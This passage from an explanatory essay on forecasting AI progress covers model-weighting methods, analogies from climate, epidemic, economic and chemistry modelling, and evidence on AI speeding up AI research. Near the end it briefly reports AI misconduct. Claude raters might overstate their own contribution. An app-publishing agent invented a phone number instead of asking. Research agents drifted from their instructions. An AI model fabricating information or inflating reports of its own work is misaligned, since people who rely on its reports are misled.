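where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the models gave to a left-out observation, and the weights w are positive and add up to 1. In the bell-curve example the best blend is about 60% of the candidate at 3 and 40% of the candidate at 4, and it stays near there however much data arrives. Stacking did better than Bayesian averaging except with very few observations.

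AI forecasters have very few observations. Yao and colleagues found that their leave-one-out estimates were poor when there were fewer than five observations per parameter, so the 15 record-setting systems that Ge and colleagues used would be just enough for a curve with three parameters. Turning leave-one-out scores straight into weights, for instance for the four curves fitted to METR's data, would also give overconfident weights. Yao and colleagues advise allowing for the uncertainty in the scores, which moves the weights away from 0 and 1.

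Sometimes the forecaster can avoid choosing between separate models by building one larger model that contains them as special cases, which Yao and colleagues consider ideal. Andrew Gelman, one of Yao's co-authors, argues similarly in *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011). He dislikes calculations that put, say, a 60% probability on an effect being exactly zero, and would rather keep the effect in the model and shrink its estimate towards zero.

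A forecaster can treat exponential and superexponential growth as one model with a continuous parameter. The AI Futures Project uses such a parameter for how long each doubling takes relative to the last, with 1 giving exponential growth and lower values giving superexponential growth. It can be 0.92, 1 or anything between, and nobody has much reason to think it is exactly 1. One continuous prior on this parameter therefore replaces separate weights for the two kinds of growth. Saturation and slow adoption involve different mechanisms, so they still need separate models.

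### Models that share parts

Suppose a forecaster gives the three models equal weights, which makes her forecast 36%. A colleague then publishes a second superexponential model that has the same equations as the first but slightly different code. If she gives all four models equal weights, her forecast rises to 47%, although the second version adds no evidence.

Yao and colleagues demonstrate the problem by adding copies of the candidate at 4 to their list. Bayesian averaging gives that candidate more and more weight and predicts worse, while stacking gives the same blend as before.

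Climate scientists have lived with this for years, because research groups borrow each other's ideas and code. Their usual practice was one model, one vote. Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, propose a formula instead:

weight of model i ∝ exp(−Dᵢ²/σ_D²) / (1 + Σ exp(−Sᵢⱼ²/σ_S²))

Here Dᵢ is the distance between model i and the observations, and Sᵢⱼ is the distance between models i and j. The constant σ_D sets how quickly a model's weight falls as its distance from the observations grows, and σ_S sets how close two models must be to count as similar. A model far from the observations gets almost no weight. If two models are identical, the denominator is 2 for both, so each gets half the weight it would otherwise have.

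In the AI example, this returns the forecast to 36%. If the new model is only partly similar, at a distance of σ_S, each superexponential model counts as 0.73 of a vote and the forecast is 42%.

Knutti and colleagues tried the formula on Arctic sea ice in September. Some climate models simulated almost no ice today, and others simulated more ice in 2100 than satellites observe now, so the unweighted range for 2100 was too wide to be useful. The researchers scored the models on past ice cover, its trend, and the level and variability of temperature. The weighted models projected a nearly ice-free September by 2100 under a medium emissions scenario, with a range of zero to about 4 million square kilometres of ice.

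The formula doesn't transfer directly to AI. It measures similarity by comparing the models' outputs, and rival models of AI produce nearly the same numbers for the years that anyone can check, so they would all count as copies of each other. Knutti and colleagues have a milder form of this worry, that two independent models might become similar because both are getting closer to reality.

An AI forecaster would do better to judge similarity by what the models assume. The AI Futures Project's three methods for forecasting when the automated coder will arrive share one projection of computing power and research staff, so together they should count for much less than three independent models. The simplest precaution is to set a total weight for the superexponential models first, then divide it among them.

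### When the best model changes

Ordinary Bayesian averaging assumes that one model is right throughout. METR's series has a kink in 2024, so the model that fitted best before it may not fit best now. Raftery, Kárný and Ettler designed a version for such cases in *Online Prediction Under Model Uncertainty via Dynamic Model Averaging*. Before each update, the analyst raises every model's weight to a power slightly below 1, called the forgetting factor, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. This moves the weights slightly closer together, so older readings count for less.

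They tested the method on a mill that rolls metal strip thinner. The mill records its settings every 4 centimetres, and the task is to predict the strip's thickness, which the gauge doesn't report until 24 samples later. With a forgetting factor of 0.99, the method effectively uses roughly the last 100 samples. The table gives the average squared error in square microns.

| Method | Unstable start (samples 26 to 200) | The rest (samples 201 to 19,058) |
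| --- | --- | --- |
| Best single model | 77.5 | 20.7 |
| Averaging 3 models | 76.1 | 20.7 |
| Averaging 17 models | 68.9 | 20.6 |

Model averaging helped most at the start, when conditions were changing, and did no harm later. In a simulation where the true model switched at sample 12,000, the method gave the correct model the highest weight 69% of the time before the switch and 65% after it.

*Bayesian Ensembling* (2025) reports less favourable test results. Dynamic averaging with very strong forgetting did well where conditions shifted a lot, but newer methods beat it on other datasets. It also behaves much like a sliding window over recent data and loses many of the statistical properties of ordinary Bayesian averaging.

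With a reading every two months and a forgetting factor of 0.9, which discounts earlier evidence by 10% at each reading, the evidence can never add up to more than about ten readings' worth. If each reading favours one long-range AI model over another by 1.1 to 1, the odds level off at 2.6 to 1 however many years pass. Forgetting also pulls the forecaster's prior weights towards equality. Two years of uninformative readings would turn weights of 20%, 50% and 30% on three models into 29%, 38% and 33%.

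If she uses today's weights for 2035, she also contradicts the method's assumption that the best model may have changed by then. Raftery and colleagues mention that an analyst could flatten the weights further for each step of delay, though they don't do so. Over the nine years to 2035, this would make the three weights practically equal and the forecast 36%, regardless of the data.

### Weights fitted to next year and used for 2035

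Even without forgetting, these methods reward short-run accuracy. The marginal likelihood amounts to a running score of one-step-ahead forecasts, so a model gains weight by predicting the next reading well, and the calculation doesn't test its forecast for the 2030s. Stacking has the same limitation because it scores models on data analysts already have.

Judging models by their short-run predictions is sound in a closed problem, where one of the models is true, because that model's short-run successes are evidence for everything it implies. In an open problem, where none of the models is true, the best guide to next year can be a poor guide to the next decade. For example, an exponential curve may predict better than its rivals in every short-run comparison until the year growth slows.

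Knutti and colleagues see the same difficulty with climate models. Nobody can check a projection for 2100 the way weather forecasters check their predictions each day, and there is no agreed way to convert a good match with today's climate into confidence about the future. They would like to weight models on data up to 1990 and test them on later years, but such tests are rarely possible, partly because modellers have already seen the later data. Weighting by an irrelevant measure amounts to giving the models random weights. They say random weights do little harm in a large collection of models but can matter when there are only a few, as there are in AI.

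Climate modelers have a partial check that AI forecasters could copy. They treat one climate model as if it were the real world, weight the others by how well they match its past, and see whether its future falls inside the range the weighted models predict. They repeat this with each model in turn. A 90% range should contain the answer about 90% of the time. When they set σ_D below 0.37, a few well-fitting models took most of the weight, and the ranges missed the answer too often. Using only one model per institution raised that threshold to 0.57 and widened the ranges by about 20%.

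To test a way of weighting AI models, a forecaster could simulate a history through 2035 from one long-range model, weight its rivals on the simulated data up to 2026, and check how often their weighted forecast covers the simulated outcome in 2035. The test should reveal if the weights carry no information about 2035, but it can't reveal a mistake that all the models share.

### A method for long-range AI models

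Bayesian averaging over a few families of models, with tempered likelihoods and some probability reserved for models not on the list, suits long-range AI forecasting best. Its weights are probabilities, so a forecaster can adjust them for reasons unrelated to how well the models fit the data, such as an argument about whether research gets harder. Stacking weights only give a blend that predicts well on data like those already seen. Stacking and dynamic averaging are better suited to predicting METR's next measurement.

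She should write down the priors on the parameters before the data arrive. She should also publish the mixture under several sets of prior weights, because changing the weights altered the example's result more than a year of evidence did. Knutti and colleagues also ask anyone who weights models to show the unweighted results alongside the weighted ones.

AI forecasters seldom publish how they reweight rival models as data arrive. Lifland and Jurkovic gave explicit weights to their growth curves, but set them by judgement, and the AI Futures Project later replaced the model instead of updating the weights. The closest published example is probably *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, which doesn't use growth curves. As Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains, Davidson treats each calendar year as one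 trial at building AGI, with a constant but unknown chance of success. A forecaster chooses the chance of success in the first year and a number that sets how quickly failures lower her estimate. Each pair of choices defines an update rule, and Davidson adjusts his weights on these rules to reflect the fact that nobody had built AGI by 2020.

Years without AGI can also shift belief between Davidson's rules and a rival model. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to the view that AGI is impossible and 80% to one of Davidson's rules, and counts 64 failed years from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field. Under Laplace's rule, which gives a 50% chance of success in the first year, the probability of 64 straight failures was about 1.5%, so her belief that AGI is impossible rises from 20% to over 90%. If her rule instead gave a 1% chance in the first year, the probability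 of those failures would have been about 61%, and her belief that AGI is impossible would rise only to about 30%.

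## How have other sciences told apart models that fit the same data?

Reweighting rival models helps only if the data favour some of them over others. Researchers who study the world economy, epidemics, national output and the climate have had models that fitted the past about equally well but disagreed about the future. They mostly had to wait or find a different kind of evidence. Chemists and engineers can run new experiments, and since the 1960s they have had a statistical method for predicting which observation would best separate the models.

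### Scenarios that part around 2020

*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 bestseller commissioned by the Club of Rome, used a computer model named World3 to project population, industry, food, resources and pollution to 2100. It ran the model under different assumptions, and many of the runs ended in collapse. In 2021, Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* compared four scenarios from the 2004 edition with data on ten variables. For each variable, Herrington counted the scenario closest to the data, provided its level was within 20% and its recent rate of change within 50%. If several scenarios tied, she counted them all.

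| Scenario | Assumption | Outcome | Variables for which it was among the closest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business as usual | Historical averages continue | Collapse as resources run out | 4 |
| Business as usual 2 | Twice the natural resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Also exceptionally fast technical progress | Moderate decline | 7 |
| Stabilised world | Also a deliberate limit on industrial growth | No collapse, high welfare | 3 |

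The two scenarios with the highest counts barely differ before 2020, although only one ends in collapse. The technology scenario fit human welfare best only because its recent rate of change was off by 40%, compared with 62% and 67% for two others. All three were within 2% of the actual level. Herrington warns that another year or two of data could reverse such results.

The data on natural resources couldn't separate the two business-as-usual scenarios at all, even though they differ only in the assumed size of the resource stock. World3 expresses resources as a fraction of the original stock, so both scenarios have the same resource curve.

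Earlier comparisons using the 1972 version of the model found that ordinary business as usual fitted best. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) reached a similar result with a different method. A search program varied 35 of World3's parameters to match eight data series, and the average error, weighted by how reliable the researchers thought each series was, fell to 0.272. On the same measure, business as usual scored 0.332 and the version with twice the resources scored 0.347, the reverse of Herrington's order. In the recalibrated run, the economy collapses because resources run out, and pollution peaks about 50 years later than in business as usual.

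Some of the fitted values are hard to believe. The search raised the delay before pollution takes effect from 20 years to 116, and the fraction of people who take part in the labour force from 0.75 to 1.02. These values probably compensate for errors elsewhere in the model. Searches from other starting values ended at different parameter sets with similar errors. Every version collapsed, but they all used the same equations, so their agreement is little evidence that the equations are right. Nebel and colleagues also point out that the data are poorest for resources and pollution, the two possible causes of collapse.

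### An epidemic before its peak

Spain closed its schools on 11 March 2020 and locked down three days later, and the growth of COVID-19 cases began to slow. It was natural to hope that a peak was near. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, explain why the slowdown didn't imply one. In their model, people who could catch the virus enter confinement at a rate q per day and leave it at a rate p, because they do essential work or ignore the rules. The virus spreads at a rate β, and infected people recover or die at a combined rate λ. Before the lockdown, cases grow at the rate β − λ. Long after it, they grow at

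βp/(p + q) − λ

The curve bends after the lockdown whether the new growth rate is negative or positive. If it is negative, the epidemic peaks and declines, but if it is positive, cases keep growing exponentially at a slower pace until too few people are left to infect.

The researchers fitted the model to Spanish cases from 1 to 29 March. The fit gave a 26% chance that the lockdown would produce a peak and a 74% chance that it would only slow the spread. The peak came around 18 April. The forecast assumed the existing rules would stay in place, but the government closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, so the peak doesn't show that the forecast was wrong.

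A short calculation with their formula shows how similar the two futures looked at first. With typical values from their fit (β = 0.425, λ = 0.021, q = 0.062 and p = 0.007), cases eventually double about once a month. If p were 0.003, cases would peak 87 days after confinement began. The two curves differ by about 6% after 18 days, which was all the data available on 29 March, and by a factor of five after 100 days.

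Better reporting would not have solved the problem. Castro and colleagues fitted the model to error-free data from a simulated epidemic that the lockdown failed to stop. The fit still gave a 3% chance that the lockdown had succeeded and allowed a wide range of paths. Some of that spread comes from the method, which allows for errors of unknown size even when there are none. They also found that adding more days of data did not always narrow the forecast. Even after the peak, their estimates of when Spain would have fewer than 1,000 cases ranged over about three months.

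The choice of model also mattered. Simple growth curves that always level off, such as the logistic, cannot describe an epidemic that slows without stopping. Someone who fitted only such curves in March would have confidently forecast a peak, because the model allowed no other outcome.

### Shocks that fade and shocks that last

Economists spent much of the 1980s debating whether a country's output returns to its old trend after an unexpected fall, as in a recession, or stays lower for good. The two views imply very different long-run forecasts, but they can be nearly indistinguishable at first. If 5% of the remaining shortfall fades each quarter, 81% of the original shortfall is left after a year and 13% after ten years. If the shortfall is permanent, 100% is left at both dates.

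Christiano and Eichenbaum (1989) examined this dispute in *Unit Roots in Real GNP*, subtitled "Do we know, and do we care?" The whole abstract is "No, and maybe not." They argued that the only testable difference between the two views is how much a shock today should change the forecast for the infinitely distant future, and they doubted that about 40 years of data could contain any evidence on that.

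One study used quarterly American output from 1948 to early 1985 to fit standard models that predict growth from its own recent values and from recent shocks. A model with two past values and two past shocks implied that a 1% shock eventually changes output by 1.5%. A model with three of each implied that the effect disappears. Economic theory doesn't favour either number of terms.

The two-term model seemed to provide evidence that shocks last. On a standard statistical test, a result as strong as the one from the actual data should occur only about 4% of the time if shocks fade. But that figure assumes that two terms is the right number. Christiano and Eichenbaum used the three-term model to generate 2,000 artificial histories in which every shock fades, then fitted the two-term model to each. In 74% of them, the evidence for lasting shocks was at least as strong as in the real data. They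 then generated histories in which shocks last and fitted the three-term model to those. In 47%, they found no evidence at all for lasting shocks. So the results cited for either view could easily have occurred if the other view were true.

The two-term model went wrong because it had too few terms to match both the quarter-to-quarter movements and the slow return to trend. Economists fit such models to match as much of the variation in the data as possible, and the slow return accounts for only a small part of that variation, so the best fit misses it. A fitted model can therefore be very good at the short run and badly wrong about the long run, and a test that assumes the model is correct won't reveal this.

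*Do we care?* had a more hopeful answer. Real economies probably have a mixture of fading and lasting shocks, and an economy with very small lasting shocks behaves almost exactly like one with none. An economist who wants to know how households will react to a recession can therefore often leave the question open. A later paper, *Unit Roots in Macroeconomic Time Series*, also concludes that existing data can't accurately show the balance between the two kinds of shock, so the dispute ended unresolved. AI forecasters can't leave their version of the question open as easily, because their curves separate within the decade they want to forecast.

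### Climate projections

Climate scientists have measured how long projections take to separate. In *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, Hawkins and Sutton (2009) used 15 climate models, each run under three scenarios for future greenhouse gas emissions. They divided the spread in projected temperatures into three parts: natural variation, such as a run of cool years; disagreement between models given the same emissions; and the choice of scenario.

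| Decade ahead | Largest source of uncertainty in regional temperature |
| --- | --- |
| First | Natural variation, 40% to 60% of the total in most regions |
| Fourth | Differences between models, almost everywhere |
| Ninth | The emissions scenario over much of the globe, and differences between models near the poles |

The three scenarios give nearly identical temperatures until around 2025, and the choice between them adds very little uncertainty for about 30 years. Over the decade after 2009, researchers could have judged which scenario the world was following from emissions but not from temperatures, because emissions differ between scenarios long before temperatures do.

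Hawkins and Sutton also compared the total uncertainty with the warming that the models predicted. Relative to that warming, the uncertainty in global temperature projections is smallest about 40 years ahead. Earlier, natural variation hides the small amount of warming, and later, the scenarios diverge. Hawkins and Sutton found that averaging over a decade instead of a year greatly reduces the natural variation, so an analyst can make near-term data more informative by choosing a better summary of them.

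Climate models disagree largely about climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. A report for the US National Academy of Sciences put it at 1.5 to 4.5°C in 1979, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave the same range in 2013. Warming during the 20th century did little to narrow the range, because pollution particles cool the planet by an uncertain amount. A high sensitivity with strong cooling from particles fits the record about as well as a low sensitivity with weak cooling.

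The range narrowed when researchers combined evidence from different conditions. Sherwood and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, used the physics of processes such as cloud formation, the temperature record since the 19th century, and the climates of the distant past. They found that a sensitivity below 2°C was hard to reconcile with any of the three. The strongest evidence against values above 4.5°C came from the last ice age, when a planet that sensitive should have been colder than Earth was. The combined evidence gave a two-in-three chance that the sensitivity lies between 2.6 and 3.9°C, and in 2021 the IPCC narrowed its range to 2.5 to 4°C.

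Combining the evidence worked because each kind has different weaknesses. Uncertainty about pollution particles affects estimates from the 20th century much more than estimates from the ice age, so errors in one are unlikely to repeat in the other, and their likelihood ratios can nearly be multiplied. The climate also changed far more in the ice age than it has since 1900, so the predictions of high and low sensitivity differ more. Another few decades of thermometer readings would have shared the weaknesses of the 20th-century estimates and covered a much smaller change in climate than the ice age.

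### Choosing the experiment that separates the models

A chemist with two theories of a reaction can test them without waiting for a natural event, because she can choose the temperature, the starting mixture and when to take a sample. *Designs for Discriminating Between Two Rival Models* (Hunter and Reiner, 1965) proposed a simple rule for choosing these conditions. The experimenter fits both models to all the data so far, finds the conditions under which their predictions differ most, runs the experiment there, and repeats the process with the new result included.

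The rule ignores how sure each model is of its own prediction. Box and Hill (1967), in *Discrimination Among Mechanistic Models*, added this, and also extended the approach to more than two models. For two models whose predictions are equally uncertain, their measure of an experiment's value comes down to

value = π₁π₂ × gap² / (σ² + s²)

Here π₁ and π₂ are the current probabilities of the models, σ is the measurement error, and s is the uncertainty in each model's prediction that comes from its unknown parameters. Suppose σ is 10 points and a chemist gives the two models equal probability. An experiment in which the predictions differ by 30 points, but each is itself uncertain by 30, has a value of 0.225. If the predictions differ by only 20 points but have almost no uncertainty, the value is 1, so the experiment with the smaller gap is more than four times as useful. A forecaster who looks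 for the date at which two long-range models differ most can make the mistake that Box and Hill corrected, because the models' predictions become more uncertain further into the future.

Atkinson and Fedorov (1975), in *The Design of Experiments for Discriminating Between Two Rival Models*, dealt with refitting. Their criterion, called T-optimality, treats one model as true with known parameters and lets the rival choose whatever parameter values make it look best. The chemist then picks the experiment that leaves the largest gap even so:

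T = max over designs of [ min over θ of Σ wᵢ (η₁(xᵢ) − η₂(xᵢ, θ))² ]

Here xᵢ are the conditions she chooses, such as sampling times, and wᵢ is the share of readings she takes at each. The true model predicts η₁, and the rival predicts η₂, which depends on the rival's adjustable parameters θ. *KL-optimum designs*, mentioned earlier for its measure of divergence after refitting, extends the idea to errors that don't follow a bell curve.

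### A reaction with a hidden step

Suppose a substance A turns into C, and a chemist has two theories of how. In the direct model, A becomes C in one step at a rate k. In the two-step model, A first becomes an intermediate substance B, which then becomes C, and both steps have a rate of 1 per hour. The amounts in the two-step model after t hours, as shares of the starting amount, are

A = e^(−t), B = t e^(−t), C = 1 − (1 + t) e^(−t)

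If the direct model also has k = 1, it predicts the same amount of A as the two-step model at every moment, so measuring A can't separate the two. It predicts that a fraction 1 − e^(−t) of the material is C, which exceeds the two-step prediction by t e^(−t). This gap is largest after one hour, when the direct model predicts 63% C and the two-step model predicts 26%. By Hunter and Reiner's rule, a chemist measuring C should take her sample then.

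But a supporter of the direct model can change k from 1 to 0.31, and the direct model then also predicts 26%. By adjusting k, he can match any single reading of C, whenever she takes it. So she needs at least two sampling times, and T-optimality gives the best pair as about 35 minutes and 3 hours 45 minutes, with 63% of the readings at the earlier time. The direct model then fits best with k = 0.42, which predicts about 10 percentage points too much C at the earlier time and 10 too little at the later one.

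The table assumes that the two-step model is true and readings have an error of 10 points. The gaps are in percentage points. The evidence is the expected likelihood ratio from one reading after the direct model's supporter has refitted k.

| What and when to measure | Gap before refitting | Gap after refitting | Evidence per reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, at any time | 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 |
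| C, after 1 hour | 37 | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| C, after 35 minutes and 3¾ hours | 33 and 9 | 10 and 10 | 1.6 to 1 |
| B, after 1 hour | 37 | 37 | 870 to 1 |

Allowing for refitting changes the best times to measure. The late reading of C looks like a poor choice before refitting, because the models differ by only 9 points at that time. Once they are refitted, it is essential, because the early reading is useless without it.

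Measuring B separates the models far better than measuring C on any schedule. The direct model does not include B, so it predicts none, whatever the value of k. One reading of B after an hour provides as much evidence as about 14 well-timed readings of C.

Measuring A is more useful than it looks from the table. It can't separate the models on its own, but it would show that A disappears at a rate of 1 per hour, so the direct model's supporter could no longer change k to 0.31 or 0.42. With k fixed, a single reading of C after one hour is about as useful as a reading of B. An observation that both models predict equally well can still be useful if it fixes a number that one side would otherwise adjust.

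The method cannot separate the two models when the direct model is the true one. If the second step of the two-step model is extremely fast, B vanishes almost as soon as it forms, and the model's predictions become practically the same as the direct model's. T is then zero for every design, and the chemist can only show that B, if it exists, lasts too short a time to detect. Exponential and superexponential growth are related in the same way, since a superexponential curve can be arbitrarily close to an exponential.

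### When nobody can set the inputs

AI forecasters cannot choose their inputs as the chemist does. They can't run 2027 twice, once with the planned computing power and once with half of it. Macroeconomists and climate scientists face the same limit, so they rely on changes they didn't cause. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, James Hansen and colleagues predicted that its particles would cool the planet by about half a degree within roughly a year, and the planet cooled by about that much. An abrupt change in the supply of AI chips could give forecasters a similar test if they had already published what their models implied.

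Researchers can choose which quantity to measure, and the World3 comparison shows how much this matters. The technology scenario assumes that annual pollution is 10% lower in 2020 than in 2000 and 48% lower by 2040. Herrington measured pollution by carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and discarded plastic. Both build up over decades, so they hardly differed between her scenarios. Annual emissions of carbon dioxide had been rising, which she mentions as a reason to find the technology scenario's targets unrealistic. Emissions could therefore count against that scenario years before accumulated pollution did, because the scenario makes direct assumptions about annual pollution, while accumulated pollution changes slowly.

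Forecasters can also fix their predictions before the data arrive, which limits refitting, as measuring A does. With the hypothetical curves E and S, fixing E's line in advance raised the evidence after two years from 1.7:1 to 4,300:1.

A prediction fixed in advance still needs to allow for changes in its inputs. The forecast for Spain assumed the rules in force on 29 March, and the government changed them the next day, so the peak in April couldn't show whether the forecast had been sound. If the researchers had also published a forecast for stricter confinement, the data could have tested that one. AI forecasters can write down what each model predicts for several rates of growth in computing power, then score the prediction for the rate that occurs.

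## Which measurements could separate rival AI models early?

A measurement can separate two models early only if it would give different results under each, even after both sides have adjusted their parameters. This is the idea behind T-optimality. Most headline numbers about AI don't meet this condition. Much of the disagreement about the 2030s comes down to two models of AI research. In a runaway model, AI speeds up AI research so much that progress keeps accelerating by itself. In a fading model, AI also speeds up research, but each round of improvement adds less than the one before. The two models can make the same predictions about how impressive next year's systems will be but different predictions about what is happening inside the companies that build them.

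### How strong is the research loop?

Suppose an AI company finds a way to get 10% more out of the computing power it uses for training. Its next system is slightly more capable and helps the researchers slightly more, so they find further gains. The feedback loop is a runaway if those gains exceed 10%, and it fades if they are smaller.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this into a formula:

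loop strength = return to research × effect of ability on research effort × effect of efficiency on ability

If the loop strength is above 1, progress accelerates even when the company stops adding staff and computing power, which the researchers call self-sustaining acceleration. They put the return to research at about 1, because training efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a system's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They had almost no evidence on how much a system's ability raises research effort, so they calculated that each additional point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15% for the loop strength to reach 1.

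Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that engineers' productivity actually rises 9% with each point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when nobody had shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

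| Research gain per index point | Loop strength | Original gain | Gain after one trip round the loop | After two trips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9% | 0.59 | 10% | 5.7% | 3.3% |
| 15.4% | 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 1.3 | 10% | 13% | 17% |

The 15% threshold depends on the growth rate of training efficiency, which is disputed. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales to tenfold. At 2.5-fold the threshold would be 18%, and at tenfold it would be 7%, which the 9% already exceeds. But the tenfold figure fits other data badly. With training compute growing four- to fivefold a year, it implies that the index should rise by about 25 points a year. The threefold figure implies 17, and the index has been rising by about 15.

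The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the true value has probably been rising. Two of the economists, in a note that METR (2026) published, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The estimate also omits a slower loop that adds to the total, in which better AI earns revenue that buys more chips.

AI companies could easily publish one informative number, the share of their research spending that goes on running AI systems, but none of them does. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the effect of ability on research effort equals this share multiplied by a factor estimated from older data at between 0.15 and 0.3. For the effect to reach 15%, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI. This assumes that companies spend their money where it does most good. OpenAI said in July 2026 that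 the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold within six months, but this implies only that the coding share started at 1% or less.

### What a doubled pace means

Anthropic had earlier reported no sustained doubling of its own pace, but METR's November report came close to finding one. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on the company's version of the index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

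A doubled pace is compatible with a fading loop. Every gain, including gains from new chips and new staff, goes round the loop and produces smaller gains after it. If the loop strength is x, the total is

1 + x + x² + x³ + … = 1 / (1 − x)

At a strength of 0.59, progress settles at 2.4 times the pace it would have without AI's help, and then stops accelerating. A strength of 0.5 is enough to double the pace. Above 1, the sum has no limit and the pace keeps rising, but it passes through a doubling on the way up, so METR's reading fits both models. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly concludes, using a different model, that AI research can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate, and that rapid progress can occur without self-amplification.

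The next readings are more informative. Suppose the fading model predicts that the pace in late 2027 will still be twice the old baseline, and the runaway model predicts three times. If METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 is a 95% interval, a reading above 2.5 has about an 80% chance under the runaway model and a 15% chance under the fading one. A reading above 2.5 would therefore favour the runaway model by about 5 to 1, and a reading below it would favour the fading model by about 4 to 1.

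Some of the speed-up may not be real. According to Diario Popular, METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate progress, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. An error in the old baseline would inflate every later reading, so comparing 2027 with 2026 is safer than comparing either with 2024.

Reports from staff are a weaker guide. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said its newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If research effort had really doubled between the two models, the loop would be past the threshold unless the newer one was at least 4.5 index points ahead. But the company's models were improving only about twice as fast, so most of that productivity evidently doesn't speed up progress.

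### What the laboratories report about themselves

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. Apart from METR's investigation, the companies have produced nearly all of this evidence themselves.

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated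 it on a scale proposed by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works entirely alone). At AL4, which Anthropic counts as leading, AI does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration with AI, and none of it had reached AL5.

The odds that Claude led a given piece of work rose at least 35-fold in those six months. Another six months at that rate would take the share of work it leads from 26% to about 92% by February 2027. The runaway model roughly requires a rise like this. The fading model also allows it, because AI could lead most tasks while the few that people still do delay everything else. A high share would therefore only mildly favour the runaway model. A share that stuck at 40% would be stronger evidence for the fading model.

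Anthropic's raters are Claude models, so a model that overstates its own contribution would raise the index. Anthropic also expects the figures to change if the laboratories agree to slow down. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to appear fast.

OpenAI has published different measures. A chart that Willison (2026) reproduces shows its median researcher's daily spending on AI, which was near zero in February, about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. He guesses that the jump came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Spending is harder to exaggerate than a survey answer, but it measures how much researchers use AI, not how much more they discover. OpenAI also said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, but the 81-page system card, its technical report on the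 new model, doesn't mention this. Naam objects, using OpenAI's own data, that its agents are highly reliable only on tasks of about 16 minutes. Since both sides interpret the same figures differently, outside tests of whole projects would help.

### Agents that attempt whole projects

CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) runs such tests. Its core team includes Narayanan and Kapoor, who view AI as a normal technology. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue that any task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train for. They propose giving agents a few long, messy tasks in the real world, letting people remove obstacles unrelated to the ability under test, and reading the logs closely.

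In the first test, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. People had to step in five times, but only once because of an agent error, when it lost track of where to find its credentials. The test cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on development and submission and the rest on checking whether Apple had replied.

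According to the logs, the agent also invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. The published app had a sound switch that did nothing. A single success can't show how often the agent would succeed, which is what the normal-technology camp cares about. It also provides little evidence about the research loop, since both models are compatible with agents that can handle paperwork.

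CRUX's next experiment is more directly relevant to the dispute. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran what they call shadow evaluations. They took the main research question from each of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's input data no longer resemble its training data. For each question, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 for AI use and extra money for computing. The researchers who wrote the papers, after months of work on the same problems, then graded the results as conference reviewers.

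Both agents' papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question on this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The agents failed at the less mechanical parts of research. They were poor judges of what makes a result worth publishing, and they dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small tests with hand-picked or artificial data. When AI reviewers criticised a draft, the agents added caveats and kept the same approach, and neither started over. Both left more than half of their AI budget unspent. They also drifted from their instructions over the week, so both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

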